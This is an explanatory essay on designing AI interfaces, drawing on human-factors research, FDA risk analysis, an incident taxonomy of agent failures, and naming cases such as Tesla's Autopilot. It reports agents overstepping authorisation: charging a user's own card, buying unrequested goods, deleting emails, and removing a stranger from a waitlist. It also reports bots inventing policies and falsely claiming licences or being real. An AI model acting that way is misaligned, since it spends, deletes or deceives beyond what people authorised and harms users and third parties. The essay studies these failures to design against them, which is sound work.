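# Designing AI interfaces and communication for safe use

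## How people and AI systems misunderstand each other

Designing AI systems for safe use is a branch of human–computer interaction, the study of how people work with computing systems, and borrows heavily from human factors engineering, an older discipline that developed around cockpits and control rooms. Its practitioners decide what information an AI system gives people about itself, how it accepts requests, what it shows while it works, when it stops for their input, and how they can take over or undo what it has done. They consider a design safe when ordinary people, who are busy and only partly informed, can use it without causing unintended harm. A system with an accurate model can still be unsafe, because much of the harm arises from how the person and the system interact.

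In an invented case, a receptionist at an eye clinic tells the clinic's AI assistant that Dr Osei is away next week, and asks it to clear the doctor's diary and flag anything urgent. The assistant cancels all 31 appointments it finds, and replies that the diary is clear and that none of the appointments was urgent. The booking software texts every patient. The receptionist had meant to move the patients to a colleague's list. She had also expected to see a list of proposed changes first, as she had the day before, but a manager had since switched the assistant from proposing changes to making them. The assistant had judged urgency from a priority field that staff fill in only for new referrals. One of the 31, a returning patient whose glaucoma needs a check within days, waits six weeks for a new date.

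The receptionist's request was reasonable, and so was each step of the assistant's response, because "clear" can mean "cancel", the assistant had permission to cancel, and the priority field showed no urgent cases. Four separate misunderstandings caused the harm. The receptionist misunderstood what the assistant could do, since she did not know that a change to the diary would reach patients' phones or that the assistant had no access to clinical notes. The assistant misinterpreted what she wanted. She thought it was drafting when it was cancelling, and she relied too much on its report that nothing was urgent. Each misunderstanding needs its own remedy, since telling her the assistant's error rate would not have clarified the ambiguous verb, and asking her what she meant by it would still have left the priority field empty.

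### Use error, gulfs and modes

A manager reviewing the case might write "user error" and send the receptionist for retraining. William Hyman, in a 1995 editorial in a medical-device magazine, argued for "use error" instead, and the committees that write international standards for medical devices later adopted the term. A use error is an action or failure to act that leads to a result the user did not intend. The term treats the error as a product of the design and the situation as well as the person. It was meant to counter organisations' tendency to blame whoever was at the controls after an accident and leave the error-prone design in place for the next person. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, thinks even the new term may do harm. He argues that people call an action an error only when it turns out badly, although the same everyday improvisation makes the work succeed on most other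 days. The receptionist's shorthand fits his description, since a human colleague would probably have understood it. However, reviewers still need a name for the unwanted event, and "use error" at least directs their attention to the design.

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Donald Norman and his colleagues described two gulfs that help designers locate such misunderstandings. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants to happen and the actions the system offers for making it happen. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system has done and what the person can tell about it from the display. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) applies both gulfs to agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps towards a user's goal and act on files, accounts or other systems. In its hypothetical example, an agent that books flights reports only "Your flight is confirmed", so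 the traveller cannot tell whether the booking meets her constraints. A message giving the price as $350 and the arrival as 30 minutes past her deadline narrows the gulf of evaluation, and a button for finding an earlier flight narrows the gulf of execution. Norman (1989) took the same view of automation generally in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blaming "Inappropriate Feedback and Interaction, Not 'Overautomation'" in the subtitle.

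One failure of evaluation is the mode error, an action that would be right in one state of the system but is taken while the system is in another. The receptionist's request would have been harmless the day before, when the assistant only proposed changes. In 1967 the captain of the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* tried to steer away from rocks, but the ship did not turn because a lever was in a position that disconnected the wheel from the rudder.

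### Common ground

Two parties have common ground when both know something and know that they share it. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground as they talk, a process they called grounding. Long and Chilton draw on that work to distinguish acknowledging a request from giving evidence of having understood it. "I'll clear the diary" only acknowledges the request, while "I'll cancel all 31 appointments and text the patients" gives evidence of how it was understood and would have let the receptionist object in time.

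In one example, a traveller at Columbia University asks an agent for something "affordable and convenient" to the Washington area. The agent proposes a flight from LaGuardia under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. She answers that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. She had not mentioned that trade-off, and may not have known she would accept it until she saw a concrete proposal. This makes it hard to rely on users to write better instructions, since they work out part of what they want only when they respond to an offer. Fluent replies can also mislead users into thinking the system has understood them, because people are used to hearing such replies from someone who has.

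### Why more trust is not the goal

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either a feeling or the act of depending on something. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in the journal *Human Factors*, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will serve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether she accepts, checks, changes or rejects the system's output or actions. The review draws on a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but leaves it off because she has no time to engage it. Other researchers preferred to define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which makes it an intention.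 Under either definition, designers cannot learn what people will do from a trust questionnaire and need to record what people accept and reject.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. The corresponding behaviours are overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Lee and See also distinguish the resolution of trust, which is how much it changes when the system's capability changes, from its specificity, which is how far it attaches to a particular function instead of the whole system. The receptionist needed specificity because the assistant was good at finding appointments but useless at judging urgency.

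Raising users' trust in an AI assistant can make its use less safe. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, and a cautious user accepts 80 of those 90. She rejects ten right answers along with the ten wrong ones. A redesign then makes the assistant more appealing, and she accepts 95 answers. The redesign would look like a success on a trust survey, but at least five of the answers she accepts would be wrong, because only 90 are right.

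Designers can also change how much people trust a system through features unrelated to its accuracy. Lee and See report that a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one, and that pilots followed an advisory system more blindly when it included detailed pictures. As an example of excess trust, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust can also cause problems, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Lee and See therefore advise, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if people can understand it well enough to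 know when to use it.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, is the best-known form of overreliance. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, traces the idea to analyses of early autopilot accidents, in which pilots either accepted the autopilot's output blindly or did nothing because it had not alerted them. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to watch the automation while doing other tasks were poor at catching its failures. The result held with highly experienced pilots and with rare faults, and these findings suggest that laziness is not the cause. In one simulation, doing the monitored task by hand for ten minutes substantially improved people's detection of later failures. Some researchers argue that checking a reliable system only occasionally is a sensible use of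 attention, even though some failures will be missed. If they are right, users who are told to be more careful will rarely see a benefit from the extra effort.

### From control rooms to agents

Most of these ideas come from factories and flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a problem that later writers keep returning to. Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not automate. Operators then have to watch the machinery and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

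Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill fades without practice, and so does the running picture of the plant that manual operators kept in their heads. That picture took time to build, and some operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to acquire it. Yet operators usually have to step in because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need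 the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the resulting failures misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation. Disuse is neglect of useful automation, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product. Bainbridge had already described this leftover job and implied that designers and managers were responsible for it.

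*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed two decades of scattered advice into 18 guidelines. The researchers gathered 168 candidate recommendations, grouped them into 35 concepts and dropped those too vague to design for, such as "build trust". Then 49 practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, and recorded 313 applications and 277 violations. The products did fairly well on the first guideline, "Make clear what the system can do", and badly on the second, which is to make clear how well it can do it. In the eye clinic example, this corresponds to the first and last misunderstandings: products of that period tended to address the first and neglect the last. The study is good evidence that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products. However, the researchers did not measure whether products that followed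 the guidelines caused less harm, and they recruited participants through the mailing lists of one large software company.

In June 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried to do the same for agents in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*. They kept 106 of 211 papers published since 2019 and derived 14 principles, which cover the start of use, the interaction itself, use over time and the handling of failures. Several principles, such as negotiating control between user and agent and preventing unhealthy dependency, have no close counterpart in the 2019 list. Three evaluators then rated nine deployed agents against these principles on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and the companionship service Character.ai averaged −0.36. The principle on dependency averaged −1.22 across products. The ratings are expert judgements about designs and include no data on what happened to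 users.

The evidence for the 14 principles is uneven. The principle on sharing the work of repair after a misunderstanding rests mainly on a single study of which repair strategy users preferred. Many of the source papers also tested scripted agents that predate large language models. Zhu and colleagues respond that the principles will outlast any particular technology because they describe the relationship between person and agent. This argument is persuasive for the principle of setting accurate expectations, but less so for findings such as the one that incoherent replies can make an agent more likeable because users find them funny. Few users would find incoherence funny in an agent that can access their bank account. The principle on recovery also counts errors that harm trust among the serious ones to avoid. By Lee and See's standard, though, a user who trusts an agent less after a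 serious mistake may have become better calibrated.

### When the system acts

A person who acts on an AI system's advice has a chance to catch its mistakes, but that chance disappears when an agent acts directly, unless the designer restores it. This became an everyday concern only recently, as the 2019 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues show. The team began with a separate guideline on telling the user when to take control, but folded it into a general one about uncertainty after their evaluators found few applications of it in the products of the time. None of the final 18 guidelines covers showing the user what the system is doing or about to do, though this omission mattered little for products such as music recommenders.

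Long and Chilton organise the problem for agents under five headings, whose initials spell SPEAR. The first three come from earlier work by Michael Terry and colleagues. Specification is how people express intent and reach a shared understanding with the agent, process is how the agent decides whether to act, ask, defer or pause, and evaluation is how people judge whether the agent succeeded. Long and Chilton add adaptation, which is what an agent should carry forward from past use, and recalibration, which is how people adjust their trust and habits in response. The table matches the four misunderstandings with the closest recommendations from the three lists, though some matches are loose.

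| Misunderstanding | Amershi and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Long and Chilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Make clear what the system can do | Set accurate expectations | Recalibration |
| What the user wants | Scope services when in doubt | Support shared repair | Specification |
| What the system is doing | Make clear why the system did what it did (afterwards) | Make intent transparent; negotiate shared control | Process; evaluation |
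| How far to rely on its output | Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Set accurate expectations; maintain behavioral consistency | Evaluation; recalibration |

An AI system that acts for a user also has to judge what the user has authorised, which an adviser seldom has to do. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight for a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's own saved card and reports that the flight is booked. A test that checked only for a valid booking would count this as a success, but the agent treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Memory can make the problem worse. If the user accepts the charge once as a workaround and the agent remembers the card, she may keep accepting it for convenience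 and end up paying her employer's travel costs up front without ever having decided to.

One remedy is to keep a person in charge, and Zhu and colleagues want users to be able to override or adjust an agent's initiative at any point. They acknowledge the objection that constant human control reduces efficiency, and reply that the right degree of autonomy depends on the task. Lee and See would give automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. Bainbridge argued earlier that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when that is technically inefficient. Someone who delegates a task to an agent to save time may not want to accept these constraints.

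## Finding where a misunderstanding could cause harm

Previews, confirmations and limits on an agent's permissions take up users' time, so a designer has to decide which steps of a task need them. The best time to decide is before designing the interface, when the team can still leave out a permission or split one action into two. An analyst lists the tasks people will use the system for and breaks each into steps. For every step, she writes down what users need to know beforehand, what they need to see while it runs, and how they could stop or undo it. She rates how severe the harm would be if the step went wrong, whether it could be reversed, and who would suffer it. Then she chooses a control, which is any measure that prevents or limits the harm.

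At the eye clinic, an entry for cancelling appointments would have shown that the receptionist needed to know that each cancellation sends a text, see the 31 names, and have time to object before the texts went out. The space for how to undo the step would have been partly blank, because staff can rebook a patient but cannot unsend a text. When an analyst cannot fill in that space, the safeguard has to come before the action.

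### Use-related risk analysis

Medical device manufacturers have a formal version of this exercise. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62366, its standard on usability engineering for medical devices, in 2007 and revised it as IEC 62366-1 in 2015. Newman (2019), who managed usability engineering at a design firm, explains that manufacturers must treat a use error as a defect, like a failed component or a software fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the method in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA revised that guidance in August 2026, but the core expectations have not changed, according to Emergo by UL, a consultancy.

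The FDA's example is a hand-held blood glucose meter, which takes seven steps to use. The user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. An analyst could easily leave out the last three steps because the meter has already produced its result, but a person who misreads the number may take the wrong dose of insulin. For each step, the analyst asks what errors users might make, what circumstances might cause them, what harm might follow, and how to make the error less likely or the harm less severe. The analyst also considers separately what the user has to perceive, understand and physically do.

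*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) describes the use-related risk analysis, a table the FDA recommends for recording how use errors could cause harm. Each row covers one user task and lists the possible use error, the hazardous situation, the harm and its severity, the controls, and how the manufacturer will check that the controls work. Another column marks critical tasks, which could seriously harm the patient or user if done incorrectly or not at all. The FDA expects manufacturers to add to the table as they discover new hazards during design.

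Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For use errors, the FDA gives severity more weight because probabilities are very hard to determine and many errors appear only when people try the device. A rare error that could kill someone therefore still counts as a risk to address. Ranking by severity works less well for an agent with broad permissions, because almost any step could have a severe worst outcome, and a team that guards every step equally will exhaust its users. Recording whether each outcome can be reversed and who it would harm helps the team identify which steps need a strong control.

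The FDA takes its ranking of controls from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The manufacturer should first try to design the hazard out, for example with a connector that cannot fit the wrong component. Protective measures, such as interlocks and low-battery alerts, are the second choice. Written warnings and training come last because they depend on users remembering them or having the label nearby. The FDA's examples of designing out a hazard include automating functions that people often get wrong by hand, although this can create the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described.

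For an agent, the list of tasks also has to include the steps the system takes on the user's behalf, even those during which the user does nothing. The FDA counts something as a use error only if the user's action, or failure to act, differed from what the manufacturer expected. The receptionist typed the kind of request the assistant's makers would have expected, so her case arguably falls outside that definition, and an analysis of user tasks alone could miss it.

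### What past incidents add

The FDA advises manufacturers to begin with known problems in similar products, found through complaint files, staff who train customers, and public databases of device failures. Designers of AI systems can also draw on *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 695 public incidents into 12 failure modes, or recurring ways that interaction between a person and an AI system breaks down.

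The researchers started from 3,754 records in two repositories, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched by product name, by an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They excluded 255 that did not concern a deployed agent, involved no actual failure or harm, or concerned a harm that had arisen elsewhere, such as a dispute over training data. As a check, they screened 280 of the 2,775 records the searches had not returned, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, however, so the missed incidents affect the study's counts more than its categories.

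To develop the categories, two of the researchers briefly described what had broken down in 200 incidents and grouped the descriptions. The full team then revised the groups over more than 16 rounds, splitting a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. The two researchers then independently classified 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 categories, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They divided the remaining 556 incidents between them.

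They also coded each incident for autonomy. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each contribution the system made, and high if the system made and carried out decisions while the user delegated, approved or watched. They found 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, which account for many of the low-autonomy cases. The three stages in the table come from the 2019 guidelines by Amershi and colleagues. One incident can show several failure modes, so the failure mode totals add up to more than the 695 incidents.

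| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 | 88 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 | 38 |
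| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
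| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent, or to bring in a person, does not restore control | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo the action, correct the result or get redress | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user now wants | 43 | 13 | 56 |
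| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that users gave for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 | 5 | 54 |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy but take different forms. At low autonomy, a boundary violation usually stays within one reply. For example, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, the system can spend the user's money. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Undetected failures also differ by level. At low autonomy, Deloitte's report for an Australian government department contained invented references, which an outside academic found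 after publication. At high autonomy, the coding agent of Lovable, a website-building service, wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw.

Reducing an agent's autonomy changes which failures a team has to plan for, but some can still occur. If a team makes a purchasing agent report options instead of buying them, it no longer has to worry about the agent buying unwanted eggs, but it still has to ask whether the user can tell where the prices came from.

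Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a product is configured as well as on its model. The incidents fit this conclusion but cannot establish it, because the study did not compare the same model on the same task in two configurations. The researchers propose that comparison for future evaluations. They also acknowledge that they built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, which may be partly why the high-autonomy cases needed no new categories. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy cases are from the later years, so some apparent effects of autonomy may come from newer products or changes in what journalists report.

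The counts also don't show how common each failure is. The repositories contain only incidents that someone made public, so they probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Errors that an office caught in time, or that nobody noticed, rarely appear. The table contains almost seven times as many boundary violations as cases of limited visibility, but that may only mean that an unwanted purchase is more newsworthy than a missing progress display. A team should use the 12 modes as prompts when it fills in its own table, and base its severity ratings on its own product.

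### A worked example: tidying a mailbox

Suppose a school secretary has 6,000 messages in her inbox and asks an AI assistant to tidy it up. The table shows five steps in the assistant's work. The misunderstandings and ratings are invented, but a design team could produce a similar table in an afternoon.

| Step | Likely misunderstanding | Harm, and who suffers it | Reversibility | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
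| 1. Connect to the mailbox | The secretary thinks she is sharing her own inbox, but her login also opens the shared staff mailbox | Moderate: the assistant reads confidential messages about her colleagues | Partial: she can withdraw access, but the assistant has already read the messages | Request access to one inbox only |
| 2. Sort messages by importance | She thinks the assistant judges what a message says, but it relies mainly on how often she replies to the sender | Severe: it files a parent's note about a child's new allergy as low priority | The filing is reversible, but the result of a missed warning may not be | Sort only bulk mail, and leave every message from an individual in the inbox |
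| 3. Clear out old messages | She wants them archived, but the assistant takes "tidy" to mean "delete" | Severe: a family loses the school's record of its complaint | Archiving is reversible, but permanent deletion is not | Give the assistant an archive function and no delete function |
| 4. Unsubscribe from mailing lists | She thinks this changes only her mailbox, but it changes records at other organisations | Moderate: pupils miss an exam board's notice of a new date | Slow: she can rejoin each list, but may learn of missed notices too late | List the senders, and unsubscribe only from those she ticks |
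| 5. Keep the inbox tidy | She thinks the job ended today, but the assistant has left a rule that files new mail | Severe: later messages from parents never reach her inbox | The rule is reversible, but the delays are not | Create a lasting rule only if she asks for one, and give it an end date |

Step 3 contains the most obvious danger. In one real incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 of a user's emails. To guard against this, the secretary would need to know that "tidy" could mean "delete", see which messages the assistant had chosen, have time to stop it, and have a copy to restore. Removing the assistant's ability to delete messages makes most of this unnecessary, however it interprets her request. The drawback is that archiving may not free any space, in which case a secretary with a full mailbox will have to delete messages herself.

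It would be easier to underrate step 2. A child could eat lunch before the secretary finds a misfiled note, and moving the note back to the inbox would not undo the harm. A team could miss this if it considered only whether she could reverse the filing, which takes one click. The assistant might misfile such a note only once in several years, but the harm is severe enough to keep the step on the list. Removing the delete function would not help, because the message still exists and the secretary has not seen it.

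### How the analysis goes wrong

This kind of analysis can fail if it lists only the model's errors. A team could improve how accurately the assistant distinguishes newsletters from personal messages without addressing the risks in steps 1, 4 or 5. In those steps, the assistant may work as designed and still cause harm because the secretary does not know what it can access, whose records it changes or how long it will continue. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of agent safety benchmarks. In many of the incidents they describe, the agent misread an ordinary request, without any attack or unsafe instruction, and the user could have caught the error if the design had given them a chance.

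Another mistake is to enter training or a disclaimer in the control column and treat the row as finished. A disclaimer such as "The assistant can make mistakes, so check important emails" leaves the secretary to search the 6,000 messages she wanted help with. The FDA does recommend warnings and training, but as additions to a design change that cannot completely remove the possibility of error. The same applies to instructions to the agent. A line such as "never delete anything" in the prompt is closer to a warning label than to an interlock. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions, so the prohibition does not work as a boundary.

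Analysts will also miss errors because they are not the users. The FDA warns that use errors often surprise analysts, and asks manufacturers both to analyze a device's use on paper and to watch people use it in simulation. For instance, a secretary might use the low-priority folder as a to-do list, which no one on the design team had considered.

It is easy to overlook people who never use the system. The FDA defines a critical task by the harm it could do to the patient or the user, which covers most of the people at risk from an infusion pump. An agent can also harm people who do not know it exists. In one incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list, then reported that it could not restore the person's place. Wang and colleagues point out that disclosure, consent and repair all happen through the interface, so people without access to it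 get none of them. The parent who wrote to the school about an allergy will never see the assistant's settings or its report of what it filed. A control that protects her must either work without her help, such as leaving her message in the inbox, or reach her through a channel she already uses, such as an automatic reply with a phone number for urgent news.

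## Telling users what the system can and cannot do

The school secretary believed that her assistant judged messages by their content, although nobody had told her so. She could have got the idea from a product name such as "Smart Inbox", an advertisement, or a welcome message that sounded like a capable colleague. The vendor controls all of these, but it has less control once the assistant sorts her first few messages correctly and she concludes that she was right.

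Early success misleads people because a fairly good system seldom fails in the first few minutes. If an assistant misfiles one message in 50, and its errors are independent, about 82% of new users will find no mistake in the first ten messages they check. They cannot tell from ten correct results whether the assistant fails once in 50 messages or once in 5,000. Longer use can strengthen their belief that the system is reliable. Wang and colleagues include a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in their collection of incidents. After months of routine use, the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of the trip.

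### Names and marketing

Autopilot is also the best-studied example of a product name that misleads. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning the car can steer and control its speed but the driver has to keep watching the road. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports a survey of what drivers infer from such names. Interviewers telephoned 2,005 drivers and gave each the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, without the brand or a description. They asked what would be safe to do while each system was on. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for names such as "Traffic Jam Assist" and "ProPilot Assist". Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

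*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the published version of the survey, reports that for every behaviour the interviewers asked about, more people thought it was safe with a system called "Autopilot" than with one under any other name. The interviewers assigned the names at random, so the differences must come from the names and whatever people associated with them. Some respondents had probably read about Tesla's cars, so the word itself may not account for the whole gap. The survey also measured only what people believed, not how they drove.

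*Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*, from Consumer Watchdog, records Tesla's objection that the survey did not sample its owners. The objection is fair if the 48% is used to estimate confusion among Tesla drivers. But a name matters most to people who have not yet used the product, and IIHS surveyed those people. Experience does not reliably correct the misconception. IIHS later surveyed frequent users of Autopilot and two rival systems, and headlined the results *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. The owners of the three systems differed in age and sex, so that survey cannot isolate the effect of the names.

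Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", but David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said this message clearly had not reached everybody. People see the name "Autopilot" before the manual, and many never open the manual at all.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and over marketing that described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that the terms were misleading. The DMV adopted that conclusion in December, as it announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla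 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), dated 17 February, the DMV announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. According to Carscoops (2026), Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada. But it had sued over the DMV's finding four days before the announcement, arguing that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser. Neither DMV announcement includes evidence on whether drivers watch the road more closely under the new name.

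### The case of "Sam"

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out whenever they switched computers. One asked customer support about it and received an email from "Sam", an AI support agent. According to eWeek, the agent wrote that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The agent had made up this policy.

The story spread quickly among developers, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, apologised and said it was investigating whether a security change had caused the logouts. He wrote in a later post that the company now labelled AI responses in email support and had refunded the developer who raised the problem (quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*).

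A label tells customers that a person didn't write the email, but it does much less to correct the belief that the writer knew the company's rules. Wang and colleagues attribute the misunderstanding to the channel, since customers took a reply from the company's support service as an official statement. Someone who knew that "Sam" was software could still reasonably assume that Cursor had given it the right policy. A more useful notice would describe the agent's role, such as "This is an automated reply. It cannot set or confirm company policy. The current rules are on the licence page." Better still, the company could restrict the agent to quoting that page when asked about policy, so that customers' safety does not depend on reading a notice.

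A human name, a photograph, small talk, and phrases such as "I understand how frustrating this is" all encourage people to treat software as a person. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), a paper on telling players that they face an AI, summarises earlier research in which such cues made people more likely to do what a chatbot requested. It also reports that labelling a system as AI can make people sceptical or reduce its persuasiveness if they feel misled. The increase in compliance is worrying because users can't judge from these cues whether a request is sound. A warm manner may still be worthwhile in a product for lonely or anxious people, but a team should not count higher compliance as evidence that users understand the system.

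In some of Wang and colleagues' cases, the false impression came from the chatbot's own replies. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio that offered therapy claimed to be licensed clinicians and made up licence numbers. Another chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address, and he died while trying to travel there. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. A model's description of itself is generated text and can be as wrong as any other. Designers should therefore write the statements about identity, credentials and access themselves, base them on the product's actual settings, and block the model from contradicting them.

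### Onboarding and examples of failure

Vendors can use the first screen to correct false impressions left by a product's name and advertising. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* advises product teams to use first-run screens, tooltips and similar messages to explain what a system is for, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often. They should also explain in simple terms how it works, including that a generative system composes text rather than merely retrieving it. The guidance is based on a review of research, and Microsoft warns that many measures against overreliance can backfire. For instance, the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. Microsoft tells teams to test each message on users.

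In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and had to say whether its speed control and lane centring were active. Half first received a brief orientation to the dashboard icons. Many of them could tell when lane centring had switched off, while most of the others struggled to do so. But the trained volunteers often could not explain why it had switched off, and most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect.

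After the orientation, people could read the symbol but could not explain the lapses. A driver who knows that lane centring depends on visible lane markings can prepare to steer before reaching a stretch of worn paint, while one who knows only the symbol has to notice it change. The participants were watching videos and had nothing else to do, so drivers in traffic might well do worse.

One way to teach users when a system fails is to show them an example. On first use, the mailbox assistant could show a sample low-priority folder containing a note about a child's allergy from a parent who had never written before. A caption would explain that the assistant ranks messages mainly by how often the user replies to the sender. The secretary would then know what a failure looks like and what causes it, and could work out that a new exam officer's first email is also at risk. But a vivid example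 may lead her to think the assistant fails only in this way. A team could test for that by asking new users to predict how the assistant would treat several unfamiliar messages.

### What a standing disclaimer achieves

Many chatbots display a permanent warning such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. It also leaves out how the system tends to fail and how to check an answer. A user who cannot check everything, like the secretary with her 6,000 messages, can only become a little more doubtful of every answer, including the correct ones.

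A disclaimer could still help by prompting people to think again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers controlled the quality of the advice, making it right half the time on the logic questions. One group saw a fixed line after every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

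On the logic questions, the disclaimer seemed to help. When the advice differed from their first answer, participants without the disclaimer adopted correct advice 66% of the time and rejected wrong advice 44% of the time. With the disclaimer, those figures were 71% and 56%. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the difference in the combined measure was. Participants without the disclaimer followed correct advice 1.17 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.62 times for those who saw it. Participants who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following correct advice, a pattern that appeared in no other group.

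The disclaimer made no significant difference to accuracy in either task. It also did not improve the combined measure on the bean jars, possibly because people can recheck a logical argument by rereading it but cannot recount beans hidden behind other beans. The experiment asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could not verify anything as the disclaimer recommended, and any benefit must have come from a moment's extra thought.

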